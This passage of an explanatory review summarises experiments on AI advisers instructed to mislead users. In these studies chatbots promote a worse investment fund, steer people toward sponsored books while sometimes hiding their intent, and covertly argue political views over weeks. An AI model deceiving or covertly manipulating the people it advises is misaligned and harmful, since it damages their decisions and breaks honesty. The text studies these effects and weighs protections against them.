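People noticed some signs of bad advice even without feedback. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, the adviser that was always right won 83% of disagreements, while the one that was always wrong won 53%. But by the fifth conversation, both were equally persuasive. People seem to have rejected some bad arguments without concluding that the adviser giving them was unreliable.

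In the fourth experiment, some participants had another participant as their adviser, and nobody was told whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Across the five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI adviser 83% of the time and with the human one 65%. A perfect record made the AI adviser much more persuasive but hardly helped the human advisers. The human advisers had no special knowledge of the questions, and even when defending a right answer they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. A knowledgeable human might have gained more from a good record.

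### Does the truth have an advantage?

People may not be able to rely on discussion to expose bad advice, because true claims were only somewhat easier to defend than false ones. In the first and fifth conversations studied by Jones and colleagues, an AI adviser that disagreed with someone won 81% of the time when it defended the truth and 71% when it defended a falsehood. The adviser's record could not explain the difference in these conversations.

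This advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. It is therefore little help to people who ask an AI adviser because they don't know the answer. Confidence was also a poor guide to who needed persuading, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Human advisers found falsehoods harder to defend. In the fifth conversation, they won 65% of the time with a true answer and 33% with a false one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. They did worst when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected earlier.

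People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to mislead about it. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly more resistant.

These persuasion rates are higher than in most similar studies. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and most had no strong feelings about the questions, so they may have changed their answers more easily than they would in a decision that mattered to them.

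### Mistaken or strategic?

After the first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked people how likely it was that the adviser had made errors and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. On a seven-point scale, people whose adviser had always been wrong rated these at 5.7 and 5.9. They knew the advice was bad but couldn't tell whether the adviser was making errors or, as was the case, following instructions.

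It was hard to tell from the results alone why an adviser was wrong. An honest adviser could plausibly have been wrong four times in a row, because the questions invited common misconceptions and people got only about half of them right. Four errors in a row might also suggest deceit, since random guessing would produce them only one time in 16.

An adviser that is honestly mistaken is unreliable where its knowledge is poor, whoever gains from the error, while one that deceives strategically may be accurate on everything except the decision it is trying to influence. Disclosing an adviser's interests can warn clients about strategic advice but does not help them detect honest errors.

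### A chatbot with a fund to promote

In an online experiment, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, studied advice that a client could in principle have checked with arithmetic. Each investor decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units on every purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For an investment of x per period, a purchase fee β and a final fee α, the final value is proportional to

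$$(x-\beta)(1-\alpha).$$

If x is 50, this is 43.68 for fund A and 42.68 for fund B. If x is 100, it is 89.18 for A and 91.18 for B. The market affects both funds equally, so A is always better for anyone investing up to 66 units and B for anyone investing more. Economists call the worse fund *dominated*, because it pays less whatever the market does. It still has one lower fee, which a persuasive adviser can praise.

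The researchers told a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. Human advisers instead earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose the adviser's assigned fund. Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87% | 34% |
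| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Paid lay adviser, interest disclosed | 80% | 49% |
| Paid financial professional, interest disclosed | 82% | 38% |

Since the researchers picked the promoted fund at random, the recommendation gave no information about which fund was better. As with babbling, an investor who knew this should have ignored it. But about three quarters of investors chose the fund the neutral chatbot promoted. Averaged over both cases, 61% ended up with the better fund, slightly fewer than without advice.

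Being good at the task offered limited protection. Among people who invested more than 66 units, 88% chose the better fund unaided, but only 48% did so when the neutral chatbot promoted the other one.

The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than lay advisers. Its lead over professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors consulted a professional, and the gap of a few points when both promoted the worse fund could be due to chance. Little money was at stake, since the worse fund paid about 2% less in the two examples above.

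The chatbot gave bad advice even though the underlying model could identify the better fund. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model to do this, without telling it to promote either fund, it was right in 99% of 1,000 tests.

### Does it help to disclose the adviser's interest?

Investors using the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. This disclosure barely affected the results. But investors weren't told how large the bonus was or which fund would earn it, so they had a reason to be cautious but couldn't know which way to adjust their choice. The experiment is good evidence against vague warnings, but weaker evidence against disclosure in general.

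Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one, compared with 61% when they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books. Warning people beforehand and labelling each sponsored book did not significantly reduce the chatbot's effect, as 56% still chose one.

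The label didn't even make the promotion easy to recognise. Salvi and colleagues measured how accurately people identified the promoted books, scoring anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Accuracy was 18% without the label and 35% with it. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, accuracy fell to 10%, but the chatbot also became less influential, with 41% of people choosing a sponsored book.

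Unlike choosing the worse fund, choosing a sponsored book isn't necessarily a mistake. People who had heard the chatbot's sales talk were about as likely as others to keep their book rather than exchange it for a dollar. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points.

Disclosing a human adviser's conflict of interest can leave clients worse off. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that clients don't discount biased advice enough and that disclosure can make the advice more biased. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment, in which 147 students acted as either advisers or clients. The clients estimated the value of six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while clients saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Clients earned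 more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when their client's estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
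| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised advisers' suggestions by $4, but clients discounted them by only about $2.50 more, so they didn't fully allow for the extra exaggeration. The average estimate with disclosure was almost exactly right, because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice offset this. Individual clients still made larger errors, since some discounted too much and others too little. The increase in error is statistically significant, but the fall in earnings is borderline.

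Cain offers two explanations for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect clients to discount it, as in the models of costly lying. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which he calls *moral licensing*. In a second experiment, advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand before advising on house prices. Those paid for high estimates suggested $236,000 on average without disclosure and $255,000 with it, compared with about $204,000 from advisers whose interests matched the client's. Disclosure can also put social pressure on a client, because rejecting the advice now means openly denying the adviser her reward.

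How well disclosing a conflict of interest works depends on the setting. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) note that laboratory experiments have produced mixed results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

The chatbot experiments showed that clients hardly discounted the advice. They did not test whether an AI adviser would exaggerate more after a disclosure, because the researchers had already told the chatbot what to promote. A language model could exaggerate strategically even if moral licensing does not apply to it, since strategic exaggeration only requires an adviser that has something to gain and expects the client to be wary.

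### Persuading voters

Political persuasion is harder to judge because there is often no correct answer, but a chatbot can still mislead voters by making false claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods worked by getting the models to use more information strategically, and where they increased persuasion, they also made the claims less accurate. This doesn't show that the false claims made the models more persuasive, because a model that includes more factual claims in its answers may simply get more of them wrong.

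AI can influence what people do as well as what they say they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour, and notes that AI had shifted attitudes by 10 percentage points or more in earlier studies. However, people in such experiments talk to the chatbot because researchers ask them to.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied AI persuasion in ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people from three US states. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject naturally. Other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

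Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's views vary), compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. The effect of hidden persuasion is too small to distinguish from zero. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the two effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Hidden persuasion failed partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it, 40% of users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. This can't be the whole explanation, because even if the entire effect came from the other 60%, it would average only 0.057 standard deviations among them, less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The chatbot was also supposed to mention basic income only in passing.

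The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of open persuasion, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately. In a separate test, they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Users' opinions of social media became 0.17 standard deviations more favourable at first, and were still 0.10 more favourable three weeks later. The small effect of hidden persuasion is reassuring for subjects that users seldom raise, but less so when a voter asks a chatbot which candidate to support.

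### When a group relies on the same chatbot

A majority vote can amplify whatever most members already favour, as it did with the lying adviser in Kurvers and colleagues' experiments. Suppose five investors in Greubel and colleagues' experiment voted on which fund was better for all of them. If each had a 64% chance of being right, the majority would be right 75% of the time. If each first consulted a chatbot that promoted the worse fund, their individual chances would fall to 34% and the majority's to 22%.

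These figures assume that members vote independently. Discussion could help if someone noticed the error and explained it, or make matters worse if members repeated the chatbot's arguments to each other.

### Comparing the protections

| Protection | What it needs | Tests with AI advisers | Evidence from human advisers or theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt feedback | Clear results soon after the advice, and repeated use of the same adviser | Jones and colleagues: much less trust in an adviser that was always wrong | Clients trusted honest advisers more when they could see each lie |
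| Disclosure | A client who knows which way the adviser leans and how far to correct | Greubel and colleagues, Salvi and colleagues: no significant protection | Cain and colleagues: more exaggeration and larger errors |
| A second adviser | Someone who does not share the first adviser's bias | Rahman and colleagues: debate between two copies of a model raised accuracy | Robertson: better decisions with an unbiased adviser available |
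| Independent checking | A question with a checkable answer, and a checker with no stake in it | Only the model's own accuracy without sales instructions, not its effect on clients | A client learns more when advisers cannot make false claims |

Feedback is the protection with the clearest support, but for many important decisions it doesn't come in time. Someone choosing a pension may wait decades for the result, and even then luck may obscure whether the advice was good. Feedback also has to be about the right adviser. In the coin experiment, clients learned the true values in the last three rounds and did no better, but they had little chance to work out whom to distrust because their advice came from a randomly chosen adviser each time.

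A second adviser can help with a single decision. In experiments with people, Robertson's *Biased Advice* (2010) found that disclosure improved clients' decisions when an unbiased adviser was also available. Having an unbiased adviser mattered more than anything else he tested. But people were poor judges of when they needed one, so he suggests requiring or subsidising second opinions rather than leaving clients to seek them. For AI advice, a second chatbot with the same sponsor would not be an unbiased adviser, and a second copy of the same model might repeat an honest mistake.

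Independent checks don't require the client to spot a bad argument. Greubel and colleagues propose that firms screen out any product that pays less than an equivalent one in every circumstance, unless they can document why it suits a particular client. A client could also ask a model that hasn't been instructed to sell him anything. In their tests, such a model almost always identified the better fund. Neither idea has the kind of evidence that feedback has, because the experiment didn't test whether clients would use such a check or believe it over a persuasive chatbot. Screening also works only for products that can be compared by calculation, so it couldn't be used for most choices between books or political candidates.
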